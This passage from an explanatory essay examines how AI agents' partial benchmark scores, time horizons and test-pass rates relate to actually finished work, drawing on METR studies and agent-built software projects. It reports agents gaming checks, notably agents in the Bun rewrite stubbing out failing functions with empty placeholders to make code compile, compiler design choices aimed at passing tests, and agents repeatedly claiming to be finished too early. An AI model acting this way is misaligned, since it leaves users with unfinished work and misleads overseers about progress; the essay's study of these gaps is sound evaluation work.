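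Near-misses were also a small minority of the failures, 90 out of 732. At most 223 failed runs got half or more of the available credit. Most failures were timeouts, in which the agent was still working when the 90-minute limit expired. Timed-out runs averaged between 0.10 and 0.35, depending on the model, so the typical failed run scored far below 90%.

The paper's breakdown of failures lists 518 timeouts among 660 unresolved runs, but 782 runs minus 50 passes leaves 732 failures. The missing 72 match the number of failures by Grok 4.5 plus those by either GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol (the two GPT models passed seven tasks each). Perhaps Li and colleagues made the breakdown for 15 models and added two others later, though the paper does not say so. The discrepancy doesn't change the conclusion about timeouts, which were 71% of all failures if none of the missing runs timed out and 81% if all of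 them did.

In another 124 runs, the agent stopped on its own before the limit. Li and colleagues call 14 of these "false finishes" because the agent had scored at least 0.75 but had not satisfied the hidden tests. These runs most resemble work reported as nearly finished, although the definition depends on when the agent stopped, not on what it said. Half of them came from a single task, in which seven models stopped work on the same set of legal matters with scores between 0.80 and 0.87 and about 20 minutes left. This agreement suggests that some of the task's requirements were hard to notice, which makes the 14 cases weaker evidence of a general habit. Other studies examine what agents claim when they stop.

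### A score every half hour

An agent stopped at a time limit might have scored very differently in a longer run. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, October 2026) doubled the limit to three hours and ran the grader every 30 minutes. It kept the 46 original tasks and added 31. In most of the new tasks, the agent is given examples of a hidden program's inputs and outputs and must write a program that behaves the same way.

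Of the 15 models tested, GPT-6 Astra did best, with an average partial score of 0.69. It passed 37 of the 77 tasks (48.1%) at the 0.95 threshold and got a perfect score on 42.9%. The older GPT-5.6 Sol followed with an average of 0.67 and 32 passes. In July, Sol had passed 7 of the 46 original tasks. In October, it passed 14 of 47, which were the same tasks plus one new one. Li and colleagues had doubled the time allowed and repaired faults in the tasks and the harness, so the improvement may have several causes.

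The median successful run took 57 minutes to pass, and 42% of the successes came after the first hour, with 21% coming after the second. If the test had ended after an hour, those later runs would have received partial scores, and readers might have concluded that the agents could not finish the tasks.

The half-hourly scores also show progress within a run, unlike the scores in *OSWorld 2.0* and the July benchmark. The average score rose from 0.29 after 30 minutes to 0.43 at the end. Of 693 runs, 267 gained more than 0.05 after the first half hour, and 60 runs that had not passed by then passed later. Even among runs that never passed, each model's average score was higher after three hours than after one.

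Some agents leveled off sooner than others. On the group of older tasks, GPT-6 Astra averaged 0.53 after an hour and 0.56 after three, while GPT-5.6 Sol went from 0.53 to 0.58. Astra's curve only slightly resembles that of a stalled project, because it averages many tasks, some of them finished, and levels off at just over half of the available credit. It also includes no progress reports from the agent, which the 90% syndrome requires.

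Scores can also fall. In 65 runs, the final score was more than 0.05 below the score after 30 or 60 minutes. Most of these runs were games and puzzles, where a bad move or an overwritten file can undo earlier work. The work itself got worse in these runs, whereas the apparent percentage for a human project usually drops only when someone discovers old faults.

On 30 of the new tasks, the models averaged 0.221 when only full success counted and 0.653 with partial credit, which a run earns by advancing through a "ladder" of six stages. Li and colleagues, who designed the ladder, conclude that scoring by outcome alone discards a great deal of real progress. That may be true, but the size of the gap also depends on how easy the lower stages are.

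Li and colleagues found 24 tasks that no model passed. If agents mostly failed at the last step, these tasks should have high partial scores, but on nine of them no model scored above 0.2. Eight of those nine required the agent to find and repair faults in a data-analysis program. They conclude that the main difficulty is long stretches of debugging, "not a single missing final step".

Li and colleagues estimate that the third hour accounted for 51% of the money spent and 21% of the successes, so each success in that hour cost $708, compared with $90 in the first. This comes closer to measuring the last stretch than the token comparison in *OSWorld 2.0* does, but it doesn't isolate that stretch, because the $708 includes the cost of all the runs that continued into the third hour and never passed. The price of each step also rises during a run, because the agent resends its entire history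 to the model every time. The estimate ignores the discounts that some companies give for repeated text, so the true ratio between the third-hour and first-hour costs is probably smaller.

The October benchmark also recorded when agents claimed to be finished. GPT-6 Astra made its first claim after a median of 7 minutes and made an average of 24 claims in runs it never passed. Across all models, 92% of the claims came from runs that never passed. These numbers are weaker evidence about honesty than they seem, because the harness checks each claim and sends the agent back to work if it is wrong. An agent therefore loses little by claiming too early, and one unsuccessful run can produce dozens of false claims.

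### Ranking agents and measuring progress

Partial credit is useful when completion rates are too low to distinguish between agents. In the July benchmark, 10 of the 17 models had no perfect runs, so a ranking by full completion would tie them for last. Khanal and colleagues argue that an agent that completes eight of ten subtasks is meaningfully better than one that completes one of ten, though both fail. Kimi K2.6 passed no tasks in July but had five near-misses, and Li and colleagues expect such cases to show improvement before the pass rate does. This helps developers who can't wait for an agent's first complete success to judge whether a change helped.

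The finer ranking that partial scores give isn't always reliable. Four models passed one task each in July, and their average partial scores ranged from 0.27 to 0.32. With one run per task, differences that small could easily be due to chance. Partial scores can also rank models in a different order than completed tasks do. In *OSWorld 2.0*, GPT-5.5 had a slightly higher partial score than Opus 4.7 with batched actions, but it completed fewer tasks. A buyer who needs finished work would prefer Opus 4.7 if cost didn't matter.

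An agent's partial score can depend more on how finely the benchmark's designers divide the task than on what the agent does. In *Benchmarking Agent Memory in Interdependent Multi-Session Agentic Tasks*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to plan group trips that gained one traveler at a time. Each traveler's itinerary had 30 slots, many of which depended on other travelers' plans. Gemini 3 Flash planned no complete trip correctly and got only 1% of the individual itineraries right. Since all the agents scored close to zero on both measures, He and colleagues added a "soft" score for the share of requirements that each itinerary satisfied. Gemini 3 Flash scored 62% on this measure.

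As intended, the soft score made it possible to rank the other models that worked from their full history, which scored between 19% and 52%. But someone who heard only that an agent was "at 62%" on planning a trip would be unlikely to guess that almost every traveler's itinerary contained a mistake.

In another task in the same benchmark, the agent buys six related products in sequence, and each counts as a sixth of the score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 79% but completed only 12% of the bundles. If a completed bundle means six correct purchases, the failed ones averaged about four and a half. But each purchase has to be compatible with the earlier ones, as when a television stand must be wide enough for the television. If the television is wrong, the agent may have to replace the stand too, so one failed checkpoint can require as much rework as several.

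A partial score can be lower than the completion rate. He and colleagues also gave agents web searches that became more specific with each question, and counted a task as successful if the last answer was right. An agent that looked up its notes by keyword search succeeded on 28% of these tasks but answered only 9% of the questions correctly on average, because it could get earlier questions wrong and still find the final answer. For someone who wants only that answer, the 9% understates the agent's success, whereas partial scores usually overstate it.

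Some partial scores cannot sensibly be read as a share of the work completed. In one of the games that Li and colleagues use, the agent plays chess against a superhuman engine, and its score depends on how long it survives before checkmate. Surviving longer is a better performance, but it does not mean the agent is closer to winning.

The wording of benchmark papers makes the confusion more likely. The July paper, for example, treats the share of checks passed as the share of work done. A caption describes partial rewards as showing "how far models are into completing the task", and the text describes runs that score between 0.75 and 0.95 as close to completion.

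One could measure what a score of 90% implies about the rest of a run by collecting many runs that scored near 90% at a known time and recording how many finished and how long that took. The half-hourly scores of the October benchmark are a start. Li and colleagues plot each run's score after 30 and 60 minutes against its final score. Some runs began high and finished, some stayed where they were, and some ended lower.

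## Success rates and the length of a task

The best agent on *OSWorld 2.0* earned 54.8% of the credit on average but completed only 20.6% of the tasks. A gap like this appears even when every step of a task is equally hard, so it doesn't show that the agent does most of each task easily and then fails at the end.

### A hundred equal steps

Suppose a task has n steps that an agent must do in order. It gets each step right with probability p, whatever happened before, and its first mistake ends the run. To complete the task, it has to get all n steps right:

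completion rate = pⁿ

The chance that it gets at least k steps done is pᵏ. Adding these chances for every k from 1 to n gives the average number of steps done, and dividing by n gives the average fraction of the task:

mean fraction = (p + p² + … + pⁿ) / n = p(1 − pⁿ) / (n(1 − p))

If an agent has a 99% chance of completing each step of a 100-step task and stops at its first failure, it completes 37% of its runs and gets through 63% of the task on average. The two figures differ even though every step is equally hard.

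If an agent gets each of the first nine steps of a ten-step task right with probability 0.99 and the last with probability 0.3, it completes 27% of its runs and gets through 88% of the task on average.

| | 100 equal steps | Nine easy steps and a hard one |
|---|---|---|
| Completion rate | 37% | 27% |
| Mean fraction of the task done | 63% | 88% |
| Runs that fail in the first tenth | 9.6% | 1% |
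| Runs that reach the last tenth | 40% | 91% |
| Share of those that fail there | 9.6% | 70% |

Both tasks produce a gap between the averages, so a gap doesn't show that the ending is hard. The last row shows whether it is, by giving the hazard rate for the final tenth. This is the number of runs that fail in that stretch divided by the number that reach it. For the task with 100 equal steps, the rate is the same in every tenth. Fewer runs fail near the end than near the beginning, but only because fewer are left.

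The chance that a run reported as 90% done will finish depends on the task. It is 90% in the first task, after 90 of 100 steps, and 30% in the second, after nine of ten steps.

### Where runs stop

We can roughly estimate the hazard at each stage from the July results of *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* if we treat a run's score as its position along the task. Of the 782 runs, 541 scored at least 0.05, 140 at least 0.75 and 50 at least 0.95. Among the runs that reached 0.05, 74% never reached 0.75, which is equivalent to losing 32% of the remaining runs for every 0.2 of score. Among the runs that reached 0.75, 64% failed to gain the next 0.2.

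On this calculation, the hazard roughly doubles near the top. Near-misses can still be a small minority of all failures, because few runs got that far and most of those that did got no further. The hazard was even higher at the start, where 31% of the runs didn't earn the first 0.05.

There are good reasons not to rely on this estimate. A score doesn't really measure how far an agent has got through a task, because agents can satisfy many checks in any order, and the final points on some tasks reward quality. Most failed runs ended because time ran out, and a run that was still improving at that point hadn't made a fatal mistake. Pooling 17 models and 46 tasks also hides differences among them.

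*OSWorld 2.0* is a useful test of the equal-steps formula because it has about 27 checkpoints per task. If a completion rate of 20.6% came from 27 equal steps in a row, the chance of passing each step, p, would be about 0.943, and the mean fraction of steps completed would be 49%. The observed average of 54.8% is fairly close, but the match is weaker than it appears.

Tasks differ in difficulty, and for a given completion rate, mixing easy and hard chains generally lowers the mean fraction completed. For example, an agent that failed the first step of half the tasks and completed 41.2% of the others would also have a completion rate of 20.6%, but its mean fraction would be only 33%.

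The checkpoints also have no fixed order, so an agent can miss one and still get credit for the rest. If the 27 checks were independent, a completion rate of 20.6% would correspond to an average score of 94%. The real benchmark is somewhere between a strict chain and a set of independent checks, and a result of 54.8% could occur even if the task got no harder toward the end.

### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of task that an agent can complete. It times skilled people on each task (or estimates how long they would need), has the agent attempt the task several times, and fits a curve of the agent's success rate against human working time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through 50%. METR (2026) uses the curve

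success probability = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an agent works for two hours. Agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A thousand one-hour problems also don't count as a 1,000-hour task, because many people or agents could divide them among themselves.

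In early 2026, METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the specific number literally, because few of the tasks are that long and the human times for many of the long ones are guesses. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

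The trend in time horizons is more certain than the individual values. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons while allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

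### A half-life for agents

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler description of METR's data. If an agent's chance of failing is the same for each minute the task would take a person, its success rate falls exponentially with task length. The 50% horizon is then a half-life. An agent that succeeds at half of one-hour tasks would succeed at a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks.

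Under this model, the horizon for any success rate q follows from the 50% horizon:

horizon at q = 50% horizon × ln q / ln 0.5

The 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about 1/69 of the 50% horizon. METR's own curve gives very different values for high success rates, as a comparison for Opus 4.6 shows.

| Success rate required | Longest task under a constant hazard | Longest task on METR's curve |
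|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 3.9 hours | Just over 1 hour |
| 99% | 10 minutes | Under half a minute |

METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, so the last figure in the table comes from extending its curve. To measure one, METR would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Even the 80% figure is sensitive to a few failures on easy tasks. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, the 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over 2 hours, while the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 50% horizon fell despite the added successes because the failures had made the fitted curve flatter.

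Horizons measured on tidy benchmark tasks may also be much longer than those for ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the 80% horizons that OpenAI and Google reported for their internal work with estimates extrapolated from METR's data. The extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the difference may come from requests that no agent could fulfill. If more than a fifth of real requests are impossible, an agent can't reach 80% success at any task length.

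### Does the risk change during a task?

Ord found that the exponential curve fitted METR's 2025 data about as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), had found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. The exponential curve, which assumes a constant hazard, implies a factor of three. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, the factor was four, which Ord considered within the margin of error. For Opus 4.6 it is about 11, although the failures on easy tasks account for much of that.

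A comparison of the two OSWorld benchmarks also counts against a constant hazard per human minute. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 83.5% of the tasks in a revised version of the first benchmark, where the median task takes a person about two minutes. The median task in *OSWorld 2.0* takes 48 times as long, so a constant hazard per minute predicts a completion rate of 0.835^48, or 0.02%. The actual rate was 20.6%. Counting the agent's steps gives a much better prediction. Agents took about 30 steps per task on the old benchmark and 318 on the new one, which is 10.6 times as many, and 0.835^10.6 is 15%. The two benchmarks differ in more than length, so the close match may be luck, but an agent can evidently have a nearly constant hazard in one unit and not in another.

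Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that METR's tasks get hardly any harder for AI models as the time they take humans rises from about 2 to 30 minutes. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Some later analyses suggested that the hazard falls as a task goes on. They used a curve that allows the hazard to rise or fall, with a shape parameter that is 1 when the hazard is constant and below 1 when it falls. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites a study by Hamilton that found values of 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. Ord then withdrew the earlier hypothesis and concluded that agents' hazard rates "systematically decline as the task goes on".

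Zhao shows that success rates at different task lengths can't support that conclusion. Suppose each task has a constant hazard, but for some agent half of all tasks have a half-life of 30 minutes and the other half have a half-life of 5 hours. The agent succeeds at 29% of four-hour tasks, almost all of them from the easier half. If all tasks had the same constant hazard, that rate would imply 8% success on eight-hour tasks, but the agent succeeds at 16%. Someone who saw only the overall success rates would think the agent became less likely to fail as it went along. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

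Repeated runs help because they show how much tasks differ in difficulty. If two runs at the same task usually end the same way, some tasks are much easier for the agent than others of the same length. When Zhao used repeated runs to reanalyze METR's data, none of the main analyses showed a falling hazard. For the five strongest models in the older data, the results suggested a rising one. The newer data gave a similar result for nine of the ten strongest models, but for none of the ten when Zhao included only tasks whose human completion times had been measured.

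This method assumes that the opening steps of a long task are as easy as the same steps in a short task. Zhao tested the assumption on two open models from different companies. The models calculated a chain of numbers, multiplying each result by an entry from one list and adding an entry from another. Each of 100 problems came in a 24-step version and a 48-step version with the same first 24 steps, and the model attempted each version eight times. In the first experiment, Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of the 800 short runs and 573 of the 800 long runs.

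Most of the difference for Qwen3-8B came from the longer lists, although they added only 144 tokens (word fragments) to the prompt. Errors were also much more likely in the second half of the long version than in the first. If they had been only as likely in the second half as in the first, the share of runs with all 48 steps right would have been about 50 percentage points higher. When Zhao gave the model steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct 24th value, its error rate returned to the level of a short task. These results show that the later part of a task can be harder even when every step involves the same kind of work, but they come from written calculations without tools and don't show how agents behave on a desktop or a command line.

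Errors that make later errors more likely would have a similar effect. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha et al., 2025) found that a model makes more mistakes when the record of its earlier steps already contains some. Larger models still had this problem, but models trained to reason before answering did not. Zhao's models reasoned before answering, so the rising hazard there probably has another cause.

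Khanal and colleagues looked for "meltdowns", in which an agent abruptly goes from sensible work to repeating itself, contradicting what it saw earlier or inventing tool output. They found meltdowns in up to 19% of runs by the strongest models tested. Their detector flags a sudden increase in the variety of tools used within five steps, so it could count a change of approach as a meltdown and miss an agent that repeats one command.

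In the same study, task length affected some kinds of work much more than others. The average partial score fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest in software engineering, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing, so a single hazard per minute could not describe both.

The equal-steps model also leaves out recovery from mistakes. An agent that makes a mistake in 1% of its steps completes 37% of 100-step tasks if every mistake is fatal. It completes 61% if it notices and repairs half of its mistakes, and 90% if it repairs nine out of ten. Agents in *OSWorld 2.0* spent less than 7% of their effort on finding and fixing their own errors. Better checking might therefore raise completion rates considerably without making any step easier.

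### One success in eight, or eight in eight

A completion rate of 50% can describe an agent that succeeds at each task half the time, or one that always succeeds at half the tasks and never at the others. To tell them apart, evaluators run each task several times and report two more measures. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which matters when somebody can check the results and keep a good one. Pass^k is the chance that all k attempts succeed, which matters when the agent has to succeed every time.

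If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the two measures are

at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

all successes = pᵏ

With p = 0.5 and eight attempts, the first is 99.6% and the second is 0.4%. Real attempts are much less independent than this calculation assumes. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, and METR examined its results on tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If we assume a 50% success rate for the mixed tasks, the two kinds of agent compare as follows.

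| | Every task at 50% | A third always, a third never, a third at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Success in one attempt | 50% | 50% |
| At least one success in eight | 99.6% | 66.5% |
| Eight successes in eight | 0.4% | 33.5% |

The second agent gains much less from extra attempts, but it is far more dependable on the tasks it can do. Khanal and colleagues cite a real case from τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, in which GPT-4o completed 61% of retail tasks in a single attempt and 25% in all eight. With independent attempts, the second figure would have been 2%. (They label the 25% "pass@8", although it refers to success in all eight attempts.)

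The tasks an agent can complete are still much shorter when it must succeed consistently. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which the 50% horizon became about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter when four runs all had to succeed. If every task had the same constant hazard rate, it would have been four times shorter.

These measures can make a progress report misleading even when every figure in it is correct. Suppose an agent tries the expense claim eight times and a person submits the one good result. Reporting that "the agent can file expense claims" would be misleading, because the agent usually fails.

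### When a benchmark is nearly solved

People also call a whole benchmark "nearly done" once the best agents score close to 100%. Going from 90% to 99% is a gain of only nine points, but it requires the agent to fail on 1 task in 100 instead of 10. The same gain from 50% to 59% removes fewer than a fifth of the failures.

If the chance of failure per unit of task length is constant, an agent that scores 99% on tasks of a certain length could score 90% on tasks about ten times as long. Ord estimated that the 99% horizon reaches a given length about two years after the 90% horizon, assuming that horizons double every seven months. If they double every 3.6 months, as Faisal reports, the gap would be about one year.

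The remaining failures are also harder to interpret. If 3 tasks in 100 have wrong answers or impossible instructions, an agent that does everything correctly scores 97%, and one that scores 99% has probably been marked correct on faulty tasks. Even if every task is sound, one failure in 100 is consistent with a true failure rate from far below 1% to about 5%.

A few long tasks in METR's test suite can greatly affect a model's measured horizon. In March the suite contained about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. Leaving out the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the suite, reduced Opus 4.6's horizon from just under 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Almost all of the difference came from high scores on a handful of research-engineering tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are probably legitimate.

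When agents score near the top of a benchmark, designers usually write harder tasks, which is why Opus 4.8 can score 83.5% on one OSWorld benchmark and complete 20.6% of the tasks on the next. The second score is lower because the agent is measured against a harder set of tasks, not because it lost ability or someone found faults in its earlier work.

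## Work that remains after the tests pass

A run that scores 100% can still leave work to do, because a grader tests only the conditions that its designers thought of and could automate. Suppose the expense claim satisfies all ten conditions, none of which covers legibility, but the agent attached the receipts as images too small to read. The run scores 100%, but the finance department will send the claim back.

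The unreadable receipts are undiscovered rework, like the hidden faults in Cooper's projects. An agent can also omit work that no test checks for, such as a note explaining an unusual charge, and somebody still has to do that work.

If the tests cover a share c of what the user needs, and a run that passes them satisfies each untested requirement with probability s, then on average

share of requirements satisfied = c + (1 − c)s

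Suppose the claim has ten tested requirements and four untested ones, and s is 0.8. Runs that score 100% on the tests then satisfy an average of 94% of all 14 requirements. But if the four untested requirements are independent, only 0.8⁴, or 41%, of those runs produce a claim that needs no further work.

### Code that works but isn't ready

Software projects are a good place to measure this gap because they have both automatic tests and human reviewers. A developer submits a patch (a set of changes) as a "pull request", and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the main version.

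METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared the two standards on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' own developers between 20 minutes and four hours, averaging 1.3 hours. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the developers' tests, which it could not see, 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed one patch for each of 15 tasks and found none ready to merge, including the four that had passed every test.

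| Problem | Patches that failed the tests | Patches that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 11 of 11 | 1 of 4 |
| Too few tests of the new code | 10 of 11 | 4 of 4 |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 8 of 9 | 3 of 4 |
| Formatting or type errors | 8 of 11 | 3 of 4 |
| Other poor code quality | 7 of 11 | 2 of 4 |

One of the four passing patches added a function that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting an emoji in half. It passed all 26 test cases and worked the same way as the developers' version. But the patch had formatting errors, inadequate documentation, too few tests of its own, and code that was longer than necessary. METR estimated that a person would need 15 minutes to fix it.

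The average repair estimate was 26 minutes for the passing patches and 42 minutes for all 15, which implies about 48 minutes for the failing ones. The passing patches therefore still needed more than half as much repair as the failing ones. METR compares the 26 minutes with the average task time of 1.3 hours and concludes that about a third of the work remained. That share could be higher if the agent passed mainly the shorter tasks. METR calls the estimates very rough, and its reviewers were not the projects' developers.

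In three of the four passing patches, the core function was right and the remaining problems were mostly missing or untidy work. Some of this may be due to the instructions, which included running the projects' formatting checks but didn't cover documentation. Both projects also have unusually strict standards, so a similar patch might be good enough for a small internal tool.

### What maintainers would merge

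METR's next study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), used actual maintainers and newer models. It drew on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks based on problems reported in 12 Python projects. Four maintainers from three of those projects reviewed 296 patches for 95 of the tasks. The patches came from five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR did not tell the maintainers who or what had written each patch. It also asked them to ignore missing tests, which were the only problem shared by all four passing patches in the 2025 study.

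The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. Depending on the model, they accepted between about a third and a half of the agents' patches that had passed the benchmark's tests.

METR treats the 68% as the highest rate an agent could be expected to reach and divides the agents' rates by it, so that an acceptance rate of 34% counts as 50%. Even with this adjustment, about half of the patches that passed the tests were not good enough to merge. The adjusted acceptance rate averaged 24 percentage points below the test score, compared with 35 points without the adjustment.

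The maintainers gave a main reason for rejecting each patch: it did not solve the problem, it broke other code, or its quality was too low. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it also produced more patches that passed the tests without properly solving the problem. With Claude Opus 4, the acceptance rate hardly rose, but many patches that would previously have failed the tests now had only quality problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved on quality. The kind of work that remained therefore differed between models, and readers could not identify it from the test score alone.

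The estimated time horizon also depends on how success is judged. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, METR estimated a 50% time horizon of about 50 minutes when success was judged by the tests and 8 minutes when it was judged by the maintainers' decisions. These values are uncertain because the benchmark's tasks cover a narrow range of lengths, but METR is confident that the tests greatly overstate the horizon.

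The maintainers also rated each patch's progress toward being mergeable, from 0 to 100%. The human patches averaged about 90%, although the projects had merged all of them, so a reviewer can rate finished work at 90%. When METR counted every patch rated above 80% as a success, the agents' success rate was still only about half their test score. The maintainers were evidently not just rejecting nearly finished patches over small details.

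### Human patches also fail

A rejection doesn't prove that a patch is unfinished. Maintainers in METR's study also rejected 32% of human-written patches that their own projects had once accepted. Reviewers disagree about style, and a project's standards change over the years. The maintainers were also making hypothetical decisions about old problems, without the automatic checks they normally use.

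This reply explains only part of the gap, since the agents' passing patches did much worse than the human ones under the same reviewers. The comparison is unequal, though, because human developers usually revise a patch after reviewers comment on it, while the agents had one attempt. METR therefore doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable patches, and thinks better instructions could solve many of the quality problems.

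Dividing by 68% may overstate the share of the agents' patches that are good, because it assumes that maintainers sometimes reject good patches but never accept bad ones. If they also accept 10% of the bad ones, an acceptance rate of 34% means that 41% of the patches are good, rather than 50%.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that developers write the tests in a pull request to validate one particular change, so the tests may reject a different but equally valid solution. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". Overly strict tests make an agent's work look less finished than it is, the opposite of the error METR found. Such tests seem to have had little effect in METR's sample. Maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests and found acceptable ones for only 1 of 27 tasks, although METR had not chosen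 these patches at random.

### A compiler that passes 99% of its tests

The human versions of these patches in METR's SWE-bench sample changed only about 17 lines of code on average. In early 2026, 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 100,000-line C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions for a processor. Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, reports in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that the project took two weeks, nearly 2,000 agent sessions and just under $20,000. He published both the test results and a list of what was still wrong.

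| What the compiler could do | What remained |
|---|---|
| Pass 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites | It could not build every project and was not a drop-in replacement for an established compiler |
| Build a working Linux system for three types of processor | For one of them, it relied on GCC, an established compiler, for part of the startup code |
| Compile large programs, including databases and the game Doom | The compiled programs were less efficient than GCC's with all of GCC's optimizations turned off |
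| Translate C code into processor instructions | Its own assembler and linker, which turn those instructions into a runnable program, were still buggy |

Tests of correct output don't measure most of the defects on the right. Passing the last 1% of the tests would probably not make the compiled programs faster or replace the borrowed startup code. The previous model, Opus 4.5, had also produced a compiler that passed large test suites, but that compiler couldn't build any large real project.

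Carlini tried hard to fix several of the defects, with limited success, because new features and repairs often broke functions that had worked before. This resembles a human project in which corrections create more rework. But Carlini gives no test scores over time, so we can't see whether progress slowed near the end as it did at Ford and Sterman's chip companies. Some of the remaining work may have been beyond the model, however long it ran. Its version of the missing startup code was over 60 kilobytes, and Linux allows 32. The list of defects gives no repair times, so we can't convert it into a percentage of work remaining.

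Chris Lattner, who built the widely used C compiler Clang, inspected the code. In *The Claude C Compiler* (2026), he calls it real progress and compares it to an early version by a strong team of undergraduates. But several design choices seemed aimed at passing tests, and he expected the compiler to do poorly on code outside its test suite, which its public list of bugs appeared to confirm. Unlike the agent in METR's 2025 study, the compiler agents could see which tests failed and work on them one by one. They spent two weeks working toward a high pass rate, so the 99% they reached is weaker evidence that the compiler works on other code.

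### Adding tests and reviewers

If tests miss defects, developers can write more tests. Carlini spent most of the effort on the tests and the agents' working environment. When the agents began to break existing functions, Carlini added automatic checks to block such changes. When the agents all got stuck on the same fault while compiling Linux, Carlini had GCC compile most of the files and the new compiler only the rest, so that each agent could find and fix faults in different files. Even so, Carlini warns that it's "easy to see tests pass and assume the job is done".

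Tests cover more of what is needed when the goal is to reproduce an existing program. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how up to 64 agents at a time translated Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into Rust. The original had 535,496 lines, and its test suite made about a million checks that worked equally well on the translation. Sumner, who works at Anthropic, completed most of the project in 11 days.

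The agents still found ways to satisfy a check without doing the work. When Sumner asked them to get the code to compile, they replaced functions that caused errors with empty placeholders. Sumner then told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the practice stopped within hours. These reviewers saw only the changes, without the first agent's reasoning, and looked for reasons the code was wrong. They caught serious memory errors in code that compiled cleanly.

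Two days after the first full test run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. All tests passed on Linux a day and a half later. The last 2% of the failures took about 40% of the time between the first full run and that point. This resembles the slow finish described in the humorous ninety-ninety rule, but it is only one project.

Passing every test didn't fully achieve the purpose of the rewrite either. Sumner wanted Rust because its compiler rejects many memory errors, but the translation still contained code marked "unsafe", where some of those protections don't apply. Sumner planned to reduce the amount of unsafe code gradually after the release. Tests also missed defects in the Zig version, whose developers kept finding crashes and leaks even though they ran the test suite with a memory-error detector on every change.

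### More code, but how much finished software?

Two large studies of programmers give some evidence of how much unfinished work agents leave in ordinary use, which benchmarks and single projects can't show. The two studies' results seem to conflict at first.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They compared each developer's activity before and after adopting an AI tool with that of a similar developer one year earlier. The increases in activity shrank at each later stage of production, with one small exception.

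| Increase after 21–30 weeks | Autocomplete | Agents that work alongside the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% |

The total increase in commits is about 180% when commits by autonomous agents are included, compared with 30% for releases. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers left autonomous agents out of the release figure because those agents can't release software themselves.

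If commits rise to 2.8 times their old level and releases to 1.3 times, there are more than twice as many commits for each release. Some of the additional code may be in unfinished projects. But a release can also contain more changes than before, since a team that publishes a new version every month may keep to that schedule however much code it writes. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to stages that still depend on people, such as review. They did not follow individual changes from writing to release, so they can't tell how much of the code is waiting, abandoned or already in use. They also had no direct measure of quality, and their data leave out software that companies use only internally.

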